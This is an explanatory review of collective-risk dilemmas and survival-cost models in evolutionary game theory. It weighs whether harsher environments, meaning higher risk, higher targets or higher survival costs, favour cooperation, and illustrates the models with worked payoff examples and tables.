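# Collective-risk dilemmas and survival thresholds: whether harsh environments favour cooperation

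## The group target, the risk of loss and what counts as a harsh environment

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which each member of a group decides whether to give up part of what they own so that the group reaches a target. If too few members contribute, everyone risks losing whatever they have left. Researchers use the game to model how people or animals cooperate to prevent a shared disaster. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, apply it to cases as different as group hunting and global warming. Much of the research on this game, and on related models in which individuals must obtain enough resources to stay alive, concerns whether a harsher environment makes cooperation more likely. It does in some published models but not in others. Some of that conflict is real, and some arises because "harsh" means that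 disaster is more likely in one model and that individuals need more resources to survive in another.

### Free riding, and a loss that everyone shares

The public goods game is an older and simpler relative of this game. Each player holds some money and secretly decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among all of them, whether or not they contributed. Suppose six players hold 10 each and the experimenter triples the pot. Each ends up with 30 if they all contribute everything, and 10 if nobody contributes. But each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor, so a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. If one player keeps everything while the other five contribute everything, that player ends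 up with 35 and the others with 25. Taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others is called free riding. If all six keep their money for this reason, each ends up with 20 less than if they had all contributed everything.

In that game, every unit contributed adds the same amount to the common benefit. According to *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, climate change is not much like this, because the aim is to prevent a collective loss and contributions remove the danger only if they reach a specified total. Milinski and colleagues built a game with these features for a laboratory experiment in 2008. Santos and Pacheco then reduced it to a single yes-or-no choice, the form much of the later theory uses.

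Each of the N players in a group starts with an endowment b. A cooperator contributes a fraction c of it, or cb, and a defector contributes nothing. The group's target is M contributors. If at least M players contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, the members lose their remaining endowments with probability r, the risk.

Take a group of six that needs three contributors, with b = 10, c = 0.1 and r = 0.9. The payment is then 1. In a successful group a defector keeps 10 and a contributor keeps 9. In a failing group a defector has one chance in ten of keeping 10, for an expected payoff of 1. What a player gains by paying depends entirely on what the other five do:

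| Contributors among the other five | Payoff if the player pays | Payoff if the player does not pay | Gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Contributing benefits a player only in the middle row. A player in that position is pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the group reaches its target, and they gain b(r − c), here 8, by making it. Anyone else who contributes loses what they put in, because the group would have failed or succeeded regardless. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* describes contributors in a failing group as cooperating "in vain", which cannot happen in the ordinary public goods game because every contribution there does some good.

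Self-interested players can stay in either a successful outcome or a disastrous one. If exactly three people contribute, nobody has a reason to switch, because a contributor who withdrew would fall from 9 to 1 and a defector who contributed would fall from 10 to 9. If nobody contributes, nobody has a reason to switch either, since a lone contributor would get 0 instead of 1. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players who meet once will defect, because defectors always earn more than cooperators in a mixed group. Defectors do earn more than cooperators in the same group (10 against 9, or 1 against 0), but a player deciding whether to contribute has to compare their own two options.

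The verbal rules and the standard formula give different payoffs for a contributor in a failing group. Under the verbal rules, the contributor has 9 left and keeps it one time in ten, for an expected payoff of 0.9. The formula, which is the defector's payoff minus cb, gives 0 because it deducts the full contribution even when disaster strikes. *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, by Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, uses the same formula. Contributing to a group that fails anyway therefore lowers a player's expected payoff by 1 under the formula but only 0.1 under the verbal rules, while the pivotal player's gain is 8 under both. The formula somewhat understates cooperators' payoffs when they are rare, which matters for any claim about how difficult it is for cooperation to get started.

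Santos and Pacheco also hold the risk r fixed, but later models let it vary. Liu and colleagues let the risk fall as cooperators become more common and rise as they disappear. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets both the risk and the cost of cooperating change. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty and adaptive strategy* (2026) sets a new risk between 0 and 1 for every round, and adds players who pay to learn the risk and cooperate only if it exceeds their tolerance.

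### How a strategy spreads or dies out

Evolutionary modellers do without clever players. They imagine a very large population in which a fraction x cooperates, form groups of N at random, and let the more successful strategy gain ground, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others copy them. The usual rule for this is the replicator dynamics: a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With two strategies it reads

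dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors over all the groups they might land in. The sign of f_C − f_D settles the direction of change. The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed, and it makes change slow when either strategy is rare.

In the collective-risk dilemma, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is f_C − f_D = b(rΓ(x) − c). The pivot probability, Γ(x), is the chance that exactly M − 1 of a player's N − 1 fellow members contribute. As in the table, a cooperator always contributes cb but gains rb from doing so only when pivotal. With six players and a target of three, Γ(x) = 10x²(1 − x)³, where 10 is the number of ways to choose two contributors from five. If 40% of the population cooperates, a player is pivotal about 35% of the time, and cooperators in the worked example earn about 2.1 more than defectors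 on average.

A stable state is a mix of strategies to which the population returns after a small disturbance. Universal defection is stable in the example. If a few cooperators appear, each nearly always lands among five defectors and pays 1 without saving anyone, so their numbers fall again. Universal cooperation is unstable because a lone defector among five contributors keeps 10 while each contributor keeps 9, so defection spreads. Between these two extremes there can also be a starting barrier, written x_L, which is the fraction of cooperators below which cooperation dies out and above which it grows. Santos and Pacheco found such a barrier, with a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors above it, whenever the risk is high enough relative to the contribution share.

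Biologists apply a similar idea to single strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant strategy can invade a population that already follows it. In the example, defection is evolutionarily stable but cooperation is not. A strategy can be evolutionarily stable and still have no way of becoming common, because the definition assumes that the population already follows it.

So far the groups have formed at random, which puts rare cooperators at a disadvantage. If 10% of the population cooperates, a cooperator in the example finds the two partners it needs only about 8% of the time. Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to interact with other cooperators more often than they would by chance. It might arise if offspring inherit the tendency to cooperate and settle near their parents. With enough assortment, cooperators can reach the target in their own groups even while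 they are rare in the population, and defectors grouped with other defectors miss it.

### Four ways to make an environment harsher

A higher risk of loss is the meaning of "harsh environment" closest to the game itself. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 in the worked example cuts a defector's expected payoff in a failing group from 5 to 1. The pivotal player's gain from contributing doubles from 4 to 8, while the payment stays at 1 and the chance of being pivotal at any given mix of strategies doesn't change. None of this weakens the case for contributing, and the larger gain strengthens it.

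De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, treats a harsher environment as one with a higher group target, since larger prey takes more hunters to bring down and a territory under greater threat needs more defenders. Raising the number of required contributors, M, changes the probability that one player's contribution is decisive, but not what that player gains when it is. With 40% cooperators, raising M from three to five cuts this probability from about 35% to 8%. With 80% cooperators, the same change raises it from 5% to 41%. A higher target thus discourages contributing when cooperators are few and encourages it when they are many, so its overall effect depends on the initial share of cooperators.

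The effect of a smaller endowment depends on how c is defined. In Santos and Pacheco, c is a share of the endowment b, so b multiplies everything in the payoff difference, and halving it halves every gain and loss without reversing any of them. Cooperation would grow or shrink in the same places as before, only more slowly. Liu and colleagues use c for the payment itself, a fixed sum. If the endowment is halved to 5 and the payment stays at 1, the pivotal player's gain drops from 8 to 3.5, and a player needs to be pivotal 22% of the time to break even, up from 11%. A smaller endowment is therefore bad for cooperation in this version. It may help in a third version, where players draw their endowments from a common resource that contributions replenish. Chen and Perc (2014), in *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility*, find that too much of this resource undermines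 cooperation, as does too little.

The last quantity is the survival cost, q, the payoff an individual must exceed to stay alive or in the game. It is not part of the rules above, and modellers who study it mostly start from other games. It resembles the food an animal burns just to get through the winter. A group can remove the risk r by reaching its target, but each individual must still exceed q however well the group cooperates. In the worked example, everyone in a successful group survives at q = 5, but at q = 9.5 the contributors, with 9, die and the free riders, with 10, live. *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (2025) starts from much the same fact, yet concludes that a high survival cost favours cooperation. In its model, partners meet repeatedly, so a defector whose victim dies has nobody left to exploit. Whether a high q helps cooperators therefore depends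 on who dies and on what the survivors can do next, neither of which comes up when r or M changes.

### Kropotkin and the common enemy

The idea that hardship encourages cooperation is much older than these models. De Jaegher traces it at least to *Mutual Aid* (1902), by Peter Kropotkin, the Russian naturalist and anarchist. As a young man, Kropotkin travelled through Eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria, where frosts and snowfalls in July and August destroyed insects and the second broods of birds, and October snow could make a territory the size of France and Germany impassable for grazing animals. The land was underpopulated, and weather was the main cause of death among animals. Having read Darwin, he looked for bitter competition within species but found hardly any. He wrote that he and the zoologist Polyakoff instead saw animals struggling "very often in common, against the adverse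 circumstances of climate", or against their enemies. He used these observations to reply to T. H. Huxley, who in 1888 had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show.

Kropotkin is an awkward founder for the view, though. He reported large-scale mutual aid where life was plentiful, such as in rodent colonies and on lakes crowded with breeding birds. He also thought that when bad weather caused food shortages, the survivors emerged "so much impoverished in vigour and health" that no progress of the species could build on such periods. And he explained mutual aid by an instinct of solidarity that served the species as well as the individual, whereas a modern biologist would ask how each animal benefited.

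The modern version is the common-enemy hypothesis, which *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* (De Jaegher, 2019) presents as a form of by-product mutualism. In by-product mutualism, as *Game theory in biology* explains, selfish behaviour happens to benefit the neighbours. For example, a bird that joins a flock for its own safety makes the other birds safer too. The hypothesis is that organisms cooperate when they face what Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin called in 1992 the "common enemy of a sufficiently adverse environment", which can be a predator or simply the climate. The proposed mechanism is a boomerang effect, in which a defector suffers more from its own defection as conditions worsen. In the worked example, withdrawing cuts a pivotal contributor's expected payoff from 9 to 5 when the risk is 0.5, and from 9 to 1 when it is 0.9.

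Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007), in *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, described the tendency of cooperation to flourish in harsher or less predictable places as unexplained. Smaldino, Schank and McElreath (2013), in *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run*, still thought the claim lacked a theoretical basis. In De Jaegher's 2019 model of pairs, adversity makes the second cooperator's effort count for more and the first one's for less, as when two hunters can bring down a large animal that one could barely scratch. Adversity therefore gives an animal more reason to hunt if its partner already does, but less reason if its partner does not.

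The common-enemy hypothesis is also narrower than the general idea that cooperation and hardship go together, because it requires that contributing leave the individual contributor better off. De Jaegher observes that most accounts in evolutionary biology combine it with another explanation, such as reciprocity or assortment. If cooperation increased in a harsh place only because cooperators clustered together there, assortment would explain the increase.

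## The view that a greater risk of loss favours cooperation

Santos and Pacheco's model is the simplest test of the common-enemy hypothesis because only a higher risk of loss, r, makes its environment harsher. Groups form at random and play once, so neither assortment nor reciprocity can explain any advantage cooperators gain from a higher risk. Santos and Pacheco found that cooperators always die out when there is no risk. Once the risk is high enough to sustain cooperators that start above a minimum share of the population, raising it further increases their stable share.

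### How the barrier and the stable share follow from the payoffs

In a group with k contributors, each member's expected payoff before subtracting any contribution is π(k), which equals b if k is at least M and (1 − r)b otherwise. A contributor's expected payoff is then π(k) − cb.

Now take one player. With random groups, the other N − 1 members include exactly k contributors with probability C(N − 1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N−1−k), where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N − 1. The group ends up with k contributors if the player defects and k + 1 if the player contributes. Averaging over all values of k gives

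f_C − f_D = Σ C(N − 1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N−1−k) [π(k + 1) − π(k)] − cb.

The square bracket is zero unless the player is pivotal, which means k = M − 1. Then π rises from (1 − r)b to b, a gain of rb. Only that term survives, so

f_C − f_D = b[rΓ(x) − c], with Γ(x) = C(N − 1, M − 1) x^(M−1) (1 − x)^(N−M).

Cooperators therefore become more common wherever the pivot probability Γ(x) exceeds c/r, and less common wherever it is lower. For example, a player who pays a tenth of the endowment to avert a 50% risk must be pivotal at least one time in five to break even.

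For any target between 1 and N, Γ is zero when nobody cooperates and when everybody does, with a single peak in between. Its slope has the same sign as (M − 1) − (N − 1)x, so it rises until x = (M − 1)/(N − 1) and then falls. At the peak, the average number of contributors among the other members is M − 1, the number that makes a player pivotal.

If c/r is higher than the peak of Γ, cooperators earn less than defectors at every mix and die out. If c/r is lower, Γ crosses it twice, and cooperators increase only between the two crossings. The left-hand crossing is therefore the starting barrier x_L, and the right-hand one is the stable mixture.

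With six players, a target of three and c = 0.1, the peak is at x = 0.4, where Γ = 0.3456. The risk must therefore exceed 0.1/0.3456, or about 0.29, for cooperation to persist at all. Solving Γ(x) = c/r for several risks gives the following:

| Risk r | Break-even pivot probability c/r | Starting barrier x_L | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that reach the target in the stable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
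| 0.25 | 0.40 | – | cooperators die out | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 95% |

A higher risk lowers the barrier and raises the stable share for the same reason. It lowers the break-even point without changing Γ, so the two crossings move further apart. A contributor is seldom pivotal near the barrier, because too few others contribute, or near the stable share, because enough others already do. When there is more to lose, even a small chance of deciding the outcome is enough to make contributing worthwhile in both cases.

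Raising the risk from 0.3 to 0.5 helps cooperation more than raising it from 0.5 to 1, where disaster is certain. The effect of risk is also limited, because r cannot exceed 1 and so c/r cannot fall below c. If each contributor in this example had to give up half of the endowment instead of a tenth, the break-even point would be at least 0.5, well above the peak of 0.3456, and cooperators would die out however great the risk.

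### A bigger danger or a bigger prize?

The same algebra applies to games without a disaster. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) analyses a general class of games in which a group obtains a benefit if enough members contribute. As in the collective-risk dilemma, a player gains by contributing only if their contribution is pivotal and the benefit exceeds the cost. If the threatened loss is replaced with a prize worth rb for reaching the target, f_C − f_D stays the same. Raising the risk therefore has the same effect on the spread of strategies as offering a larger reward for success.

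The result supports the claim that cooperation spreads more easily when more depends on it. But a greater risk of loss doesn't make anyone in the model poorer at the moment they choose, so the result isn't evidence that people or animals who are already worse off cooperate more.

Danger and prize differ in their effect on the players' welfare. In the worked example with b = 10, a population of defectors has an average payoff of 5 at a risk of 0.5 and nothing at a risk of 1. A population in the stable mixed state averages about 8.7 at the lower risk and 8.8 at the higher. A greater risk makes success more likely and failure much worse, and a population's outcome depends on whether it starts above the barrier.

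The model probably overstates that barrier, because its formula makes contributing to a doomed group costlier than the verbal rules do. Using the verbal rules lowers the barrier from 0.20 to 0.13 at r = 0.5 and from 0.13 to 0.04 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 it disappears, because paying into a failing group costs nothing if the player was going to lose the money anyway. The stable share barely moves. So the simplification works against the view that risk helps cooperation, and correcting it makes the case stronger. (In a small population, chance fluctuations can carry cooperation over the barrier as well.)

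### When the risk falls gradually

A more serious worry is the assumption that the danger disappears as soon as the last required person contributes, which is not obviously true of floods or warming. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) let each player contribute any part of the endowment and let the risk fall as the group's total contribution rises. They call the relation between risk and total contribution a risk curve.

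In the simplest case, the risk of loss falls in a straight line from certainty if nobody contributes to zero if all N players contribute their whole endowment, b. If one player contributes y and the others contribute z each, that player's expected payoff is what they have left, b − y, times the chance of keeping it, [y + (N − 1)z]/(Nb). When all players contribute the same amount and none can gain by changing it, each contributes b/(N + 1). A person playing alone therefore contributes half of the endowment, two players a third each and six players a seventh each. The group would do best if everyone contributed half, which with b = 10 would give each player an expected payoff of 2.5. Six players instead contribute about 1.4 each, face an 86% risk of loss and have an expected payoff of 1.2 each.

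A greater danger still increases contributions here, though not by much. If the risk starts at r instead of 1 and falls linearly to zero as contributions rise, the same calculation shows that six players have no reason to contribute until r exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. They contribute just under 5% of their endowments at r = 0.9 and 14% at r = 1. In the basic game, a risk of 0.3 was enough to sustain some cooperation.

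Whether contributing is worthwhile depends on how steeply the risk of loss falls as contributions rise. Each player bears the whole cost of their own contribution but supplies only a small part of the total, so the risk has to fall more steeply in larger groups. A sudden drop at a target is infinitely steep, so it can sustain contributions in a group of any size if the risk is high enough. S-shaped curves lie between a gradual decline and a sudden drop. In one example with five players, Hagel and colleagues found an equilibrium contribution of 44% of the endowment, when 72% would have been best for the group. With a curve twice as steep, the equilibrium was 63% and the best contribution for the group was 64%.

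A steep risk curve makes a lot of cooperation possible but hard to reach, whereas a gentle one makes it easy to reach a little. On the straight line that starts from certain loss, the first person to contribute a little gains by doing so, so a population of non-contributors doesn't last. With a sudden drop in risk, a lone contributor achieves nothing. Hagel and colleagues found a similar problem with their S-shaped curve. Cooperation rarely emerged in simulations that started from zero contributions, because the first contributions hardly improved anyone's payoff.

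Their calculations also assume that players care only about their average payoff. When they added a dislike of uncertainty, contributions rose, sometimes substantially. Adding a taste for uncertainty often changed little, because these players were already contributing close to the minimum.

The shape of the curve also matters in a related game. *The Increased Risk of Joint Venture Promotes Social Cooperation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2013) models ventures such as hunts, where contributions are multiplied and shared if the venture succeeds and wasted if it fails. "Risk" there means the chance that the venture fails, and defectors lose nothing when it does. If the chance of success followed an S-shaped curve, the game could have the same pair of states as the collective-risk dilemma, a barrier with a stable mixture above it. If the chance rose in a straight line, there was only a barrier, and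 cooperators who got past it took over the whole population. The stable mixture of contributors and free riders therefore comes from the sudden or S-shaped drop in risk, where the last few contributions add almost nothing. Gradual curves can also weaken cooperation that relies on clustering. *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (2012) reports that clustered cooperators lost their usual advantage when a smoothed risk curve was combined with a very high target.

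### Waiting and paying late

Santos and Pacheco's players decide once, whereas those in Milinski's 2008 experiment decided ten times and could see after each round what the others had contributed. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated how strategies evolve in that longer game. Groups of six had to collect half of everything they owned, and each member could contribute 0, 1 or 2 units per round. For each round, a strategy specified one contribution if the common pot had reached a certain level and another if it had not. Strategies that earned more left more copies, with occasional random changes.

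Risk affected total contributions much as it did in the simpler model. At a risk of 10%, contributions fell to zero. At a high risk, players gave up half of their endowments on average, and groups reached the target more than 80% of the time. But players who paid a constant fair share soon lost out to players who paid nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in the second. Of the 19 ways to pay half of the endowment in a four-round version, the one that prevailed was 0, 0, 2, 2.

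Waiting does so well because it can make every player's contribution necessary. Suppose that six players have four rounds to collect 24 units, and each can contribute at most 2 units per round. If nobody has contributed anything by halfway, the most they can still collect is 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 units, so everyone must contribute the maximum in both remaining rounds or the whole group fails. If they have all contributed 1 unit per round instead, they have 12 units at halfway and could collect another 24, twice what they need. One of them can then stop contributing and leave the others to make up the difference.

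Holding back payments until late in the game works as a threat only if failure is bad enough, and Abou Chakra and Traulsen found that this pattern became more stable as the risk rose. The limit on payments per round determined when players started to contribute. In a ten-round game, they paid nothing until the ninth round if the limit was 5 units, but had to start at once if it was 1. Paying interest on the pot moved most contributions into the first half, though it also made the population less stable. Waiting also leaves no room for mistakes or surprises. When the exact target was uncertain, the success rate fell from 95% to 80% in one high-risk case, and to 50% with more uncertainty.

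Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, compared games of different lengths and found that early rounds can help players cooperate. In their smallest game, two players must together contribute the equivalent of one endowment, so a fair share is half an endowment. With a single round, and leaving aside players who give away everything, fair sharers do better than defectors only when they make up more than (1 − r)/r of the population, where r is the risk of loss. This minimum proportion is 0.67 at a risk of 0.6 and 0.11 at a risk of 0.9, so a greater risk again makes cooperation much easier to reach. They then simulated the game from thousands of random starting populations. At a risk of 0.8, 63% of the populations learned to reach the target with one round, and more than 95% did so with two.

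The second round helps because some players will contribute in it only if their partner contributed in the first. When the risk was between about a half and two thirds, those players made it worthwhile to go first, and most players contributed early. Above two thirds, contributions shifted to the second round, because most of the population was then willing to contribute and doing so early mainly exposed a player to exploitation. Early contributors can therefore start cooperation and then disappear. Average payoffs were lowest at intermediate risks, where failure already caused large losses but players did not yet cooperate reliably.

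The preference for waiting depends heavily on when the loss can occur. All of these games have one possible loss, at the end, on a date everyone knows. In simulations for *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, pairs of players faced a possible loss in every round, in the first, in the last, or in one random round. They waited only when the loss was confined to the last round and the risk fell sharply near a target. With repeated losses or an unknown date, early payment did better, because a late contribution can't recover what a player has already lost. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) also links uncertainty about when the game will end to players who match what the rest of the group pays.

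Hua, Hui and Liu (2023), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions*, also let the danger recur and report a stronger effect of risk than Santos and Pacheco did. With six players and a target of three, cooperation could survive at a risk of 0.25, and from 0.5 upwards the barrier disappeared. The comparison is unfair because, apart from cooperators, the population in this test contains only players who start by defecting, pay 0.3 to observe their group, and begin to cooperate in the third round if the risk is at least 0.5 and the group is short of its target. At a risk of 0.25 these players never switch, so they are ordinary defectors who have paid for information they don't use, and this expense lets cooperators compete with them. When Hua and colleagues added defectors who observe nothing and pay nothing, universal defection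 was stable again, whether or not the risk was high enough to make the observers switch.

The simulations with recurring losses also produced an exception to the rule that more danger brings more cooperation. In these simulations, greater danger meant that players lost a larger fraction of their wealth in each disaster, not that disasters were more likely. Players usually contributed more as this fraction rose. But when the game had several rounds and contributions reduced the risk only slowly, contributions could peak at an intermediate fraction and then decline. Reducing the risk appreciably would have cost players so much that they had little left to protect, so they did better to keep their money and accept the risk.

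## The view that a high cost of survival favours cooperation between partners

A high survival cost, q, can leave a free rider with no partner to exploit. In *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Oleg Smirnov argues that this helps cooperators. A harsher environment here means a higher q with the same payoffs.

### Losing a partner

The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players meet for several rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so defecting earns more in any round whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. R must also exceed the average of T and S.

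Smirnov gives each player one of two fixed strategies, always cooperate or always defect. Players whose payoff in a round does not exceed q drop out, and their partners have nobody left to play with. Everyone keeps what they have already earned. Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1.5 and S = 0.5 over ten rounds:

| Survival cost q | Who drops out after one round | Each of two cooperators earns | A defector with a cooperator earns | Each of two defectors earns |
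|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | nobody | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| 1 | exploited cooperators | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | exploited cooperators and pairs of defectors | 30 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | everyone except a defector with a cooperator | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |

In a population of cooperators, a rare defector nearly always has a cooperator for a partner. At q = 0.3 it earns 50 against the cooperators' 30, and defection spreads. At q = 1 its partner dies after one round, so it earns 5 against 30. At q = 4 cooperators die after one round too, and defecting again earns more, 5 against 3. A higher survival cost therefore protects cooperation only within a range, here between q = 0.5 and q = 3, and even there universal defection is also stable. In Santos and Pacheco's model, by contrast, a higher risk r never made contributing less attractive.

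Death need not follow automatically from a low payoff. Write s_R for the probability of surviving a round with payoff R, and likewise for the other payoffs. Two cooperators both live to play another round with probability s_R², so in a game of at most t rounds they can expect to play

x = 1 + s_R² + s_R⁴ + … = (1 − s_R^(2t)) / (1 − s_R²)

rounds together. (This x is a duration, not the share of cooperators.) A defector and its victim can expect to play

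z = (1 − (s_S s_T)^t) / (1 − s_S s_T)

rounds. A cooperator among cooperators earns Rx and a rare defector earns Tz, so cooperation is evolutionarily stable when x/z > T/R.

With the payoffs above, cooperation is stable only if it lasts at least 1.67 times as long as exploitation. If defectors with a victim always survive, and cooperators with a cooperating partner each survive a round with probability 0.95, two cooperators play about 6.6 of the ten rounds together. When exploited cooperators survive a round with probability 0.9, exploitation lasts almost as long, about 6.5 rounds, and defectors invade. When they survive with probability 0.5, exploitation lasts 2 rounds and cooperation is stable. The break-even probability is about 0.76, so even a fairly modest death rate among victims can make cooperation stable.

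Smirnov's cooperators have no memory and never retaliate. But a defector loses even more when its partner dies than it would if the partner retaliated, because retaliation would still leave it with P, the payoff for mutual defection, in each later round. Smirnov also suggests that long life may result from cooperation, whereas biologists usually treat it as a cause because it gives animals time to meet repeatedly.

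His claim that a higher survival cost, q, can improve social welfare depends on the size of the increase. At q = 0.3, defectors have 1.2 per round left after paying it. Cooperators have 2 left at q = 1 but only 1 at q = 2. A population that became cooperative because q rose from 0.3 to 2 would therefore be poorer than the defectors it replaced.

Smirnov also simulated 1,000 agents, 30% of them cooperators at the start, in pairs that played four rounds with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Defectors took over at a survival cost of 1 and cooperators at a cost of 2. The simulation favours cooperation more than the formula does, because it deducts the survival cost from earnings. At a cost of 2, paired defectors survive but gain nothing, while paired cooperators each gain 1 per round. Without this deduction, paired defectors would each earn 8 over four rounds, and cooperators would increase only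 if they made up more than about 47% of the population.

In the reviews published with *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, a referee asked how a defector survives after its partner dies, since it might die too if it earns nothing. Smirnov replied that the T it has already earned still counts, and that cooperation evolves whether it counts or not. A survivor that does well would be a bigger problem for the argument. At q = 1, a defector would earn more than 30 if it found a new cooperator in more than five of the nine remaining rounds, or if it could make about 2.8 per round alone.

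The referee also thought the model resembled older ones in which players can leave a bad partner. Smirnov answered that his exploited cooperators don't choose to leave, and that leaving saves them nothing. This difference matters to the cooperator but not to the defector, who loses the partner either way.

### When one defector endangers a whole group

In a larger group, cooperators can keep each other alive despite a defector, who then goes on exploiting them. Suppose each cooperator gives up 1 unit to produce 4, which the other members share equally. If everyone cooperates, each member nets 3 whatever the size of the group. In a pair, one defection cuts the other player's payoff to −1. In a group of five it cuts each cooperator's payoff to 2, and in a group of 41 only to 2.9. Full cooperation therefore keeps everyone alive and a single defection kills the others only if q lies between 2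 and 3 in the group of five, or between 2.9 and 3 in the group of 41.

Smirnov therefore expects universal cooperation to be stable in large groups when the population is on the brink of survival. Write v for the benefit of cooperation, k for its cost and A for the number of other cooperators. Let α₀ be the expected duration of cooperation without a defector and α₁ its duration with one. A cooperator gets vAα₀ − k and a lone defector gets vAα₁, so cooperation is stable when

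v/k > 1 / (A(α₀ − α₁)).

A larger group increases A, in the denominator, which makes this condition easier to meet, but it usually also reduces α₀ − α₁, the damage one defector does, which makes the condition harder to meet. The formula also counts the cost only once, however long cooperation lasts. If cooperators incurred it in every round, the right-hand side would be α₀ times as large. In a ten-round game with nine other cooperators and a benefit of twice the cost, the condition would then require a defector to shorten cooperation by more than 0.56 rounds instead of 0.056.

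This resembles the position of a pivotal player in a collective-risk dilemma. In that dilemma, who is pivotal depends on the group's target, but here everyone becomes pivotal because there is hardly anything to spare.

### Surviving alone

Lima (1989), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let payoffs determine survival before Smirnov did. Lima used numerical examples and, by Smirnov's account, found that players' dependence on each other made cooperation more stable. Smirnov's contribution was to derive exact conditions.

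The table and formula above leave out what happens to a survivor after its partner dies. *A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) includes this. In the game, two animals must get through a series of identical dangers, such as very cold nights, and an animal whose partner dies faces the rest alone. Payoffs are probabilities of survival, and the main measure of harshness is the number of dangers.

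In one example, an animal with a cooperating partner survives each night with probability 0.8 if it cooperates and 0.9 if it defects. With a defecting partner the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. Defecting is therefore better on any one night, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone animal of either type survives with probability only 0.3. Applying Wakeley and Nowak's formulas to this example gives the following chances of surviving to the end:

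| Nights | Cooperator with a cooperator | Defector with a cooperator | Cooperator with a defector | Defector with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 56% | 59% | 34% | 41% |
| 3 | 37% | 35% | 19% | 22% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 11.1% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

When both have a cooperating partner, a defector is more likely than a cooperator to survive the first night, but 40% of the surviving defectors wake up alone, compared with 20% of the surviving cooperators. From the third night on, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator. From the fifth, it is also the better reply to a defector, though only slightly better at first.

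Wakeley and Nowak proved that cooperation is always the better choice in a long enough game if two cooperators are more likely to both survive a step than any other pair, and more likely to do so than a lone animal is to survive. In the example, the probability that both survive is 0.64 for two cooperators, 0.54 for a mixed pair and 0.49 for two defectors. If R exceeds the average of T and S, as in Smirnov's game, two cooperators are always more likely to both survive than a mixed pair, so only the condition about lone animals remains to be checked. Even a small benefit can be enough. In another example, cooperating reduces an animal's own survival by 2 percentage points per step and raises its partner's by 3. Cooperation becomes the better choice from 32 steps onwards, because merely having a partner adds about 13 points.

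Making each night more dangerous has a similar effect. When Wakeley and Nowak raised all the survival probabilities in the cold-night example halfway towards 1, it took 11 nights instead of five for cooperation to become the better reply to both types. Unlike Smirnov's window, the advantage has no upper limit, since even after a very long ordeal a few animals survive and most of them are cooperators from cooperative pairs. But selection becomes very weak when almost all the animals die.

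Long exposure to danger favours defection instead if animals are safer alone than with a partner. Suppose that a lone animal survives each step with probability 0.9, each of two cooperators with probability 0.8, and each of two defectors with probability 0.4. In a mixed pair, the cooperator survives with probability 0.5 and the defector with probability 0.7. Cooperating is then better in a single step, whatever the partner does. Over many steps defecting is better, because a defector's partner tends to die sooner and a lone survivor is safer.

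Animals in this game also follow the same strategy to the end, so they cannot cooperate at first and defect later. In Smirnov's ten-round example with q = 1, a player that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32, because by then it no longer matters whether the partner dies. If everyone did that, defecting from the ninth round would be better still. Defecting from the eighth would not, because it brings 5 at once, while waiting with the others brings 3 in that round and 1.5 in each of the last two, a total of 6. At q = 2, two defectors die after a single round together, so waiting one more round brings only 3 + 1.5, less than 5, and cooperation unravels to the first round. The window for cooperation is therefore narrower if players can time their defection.

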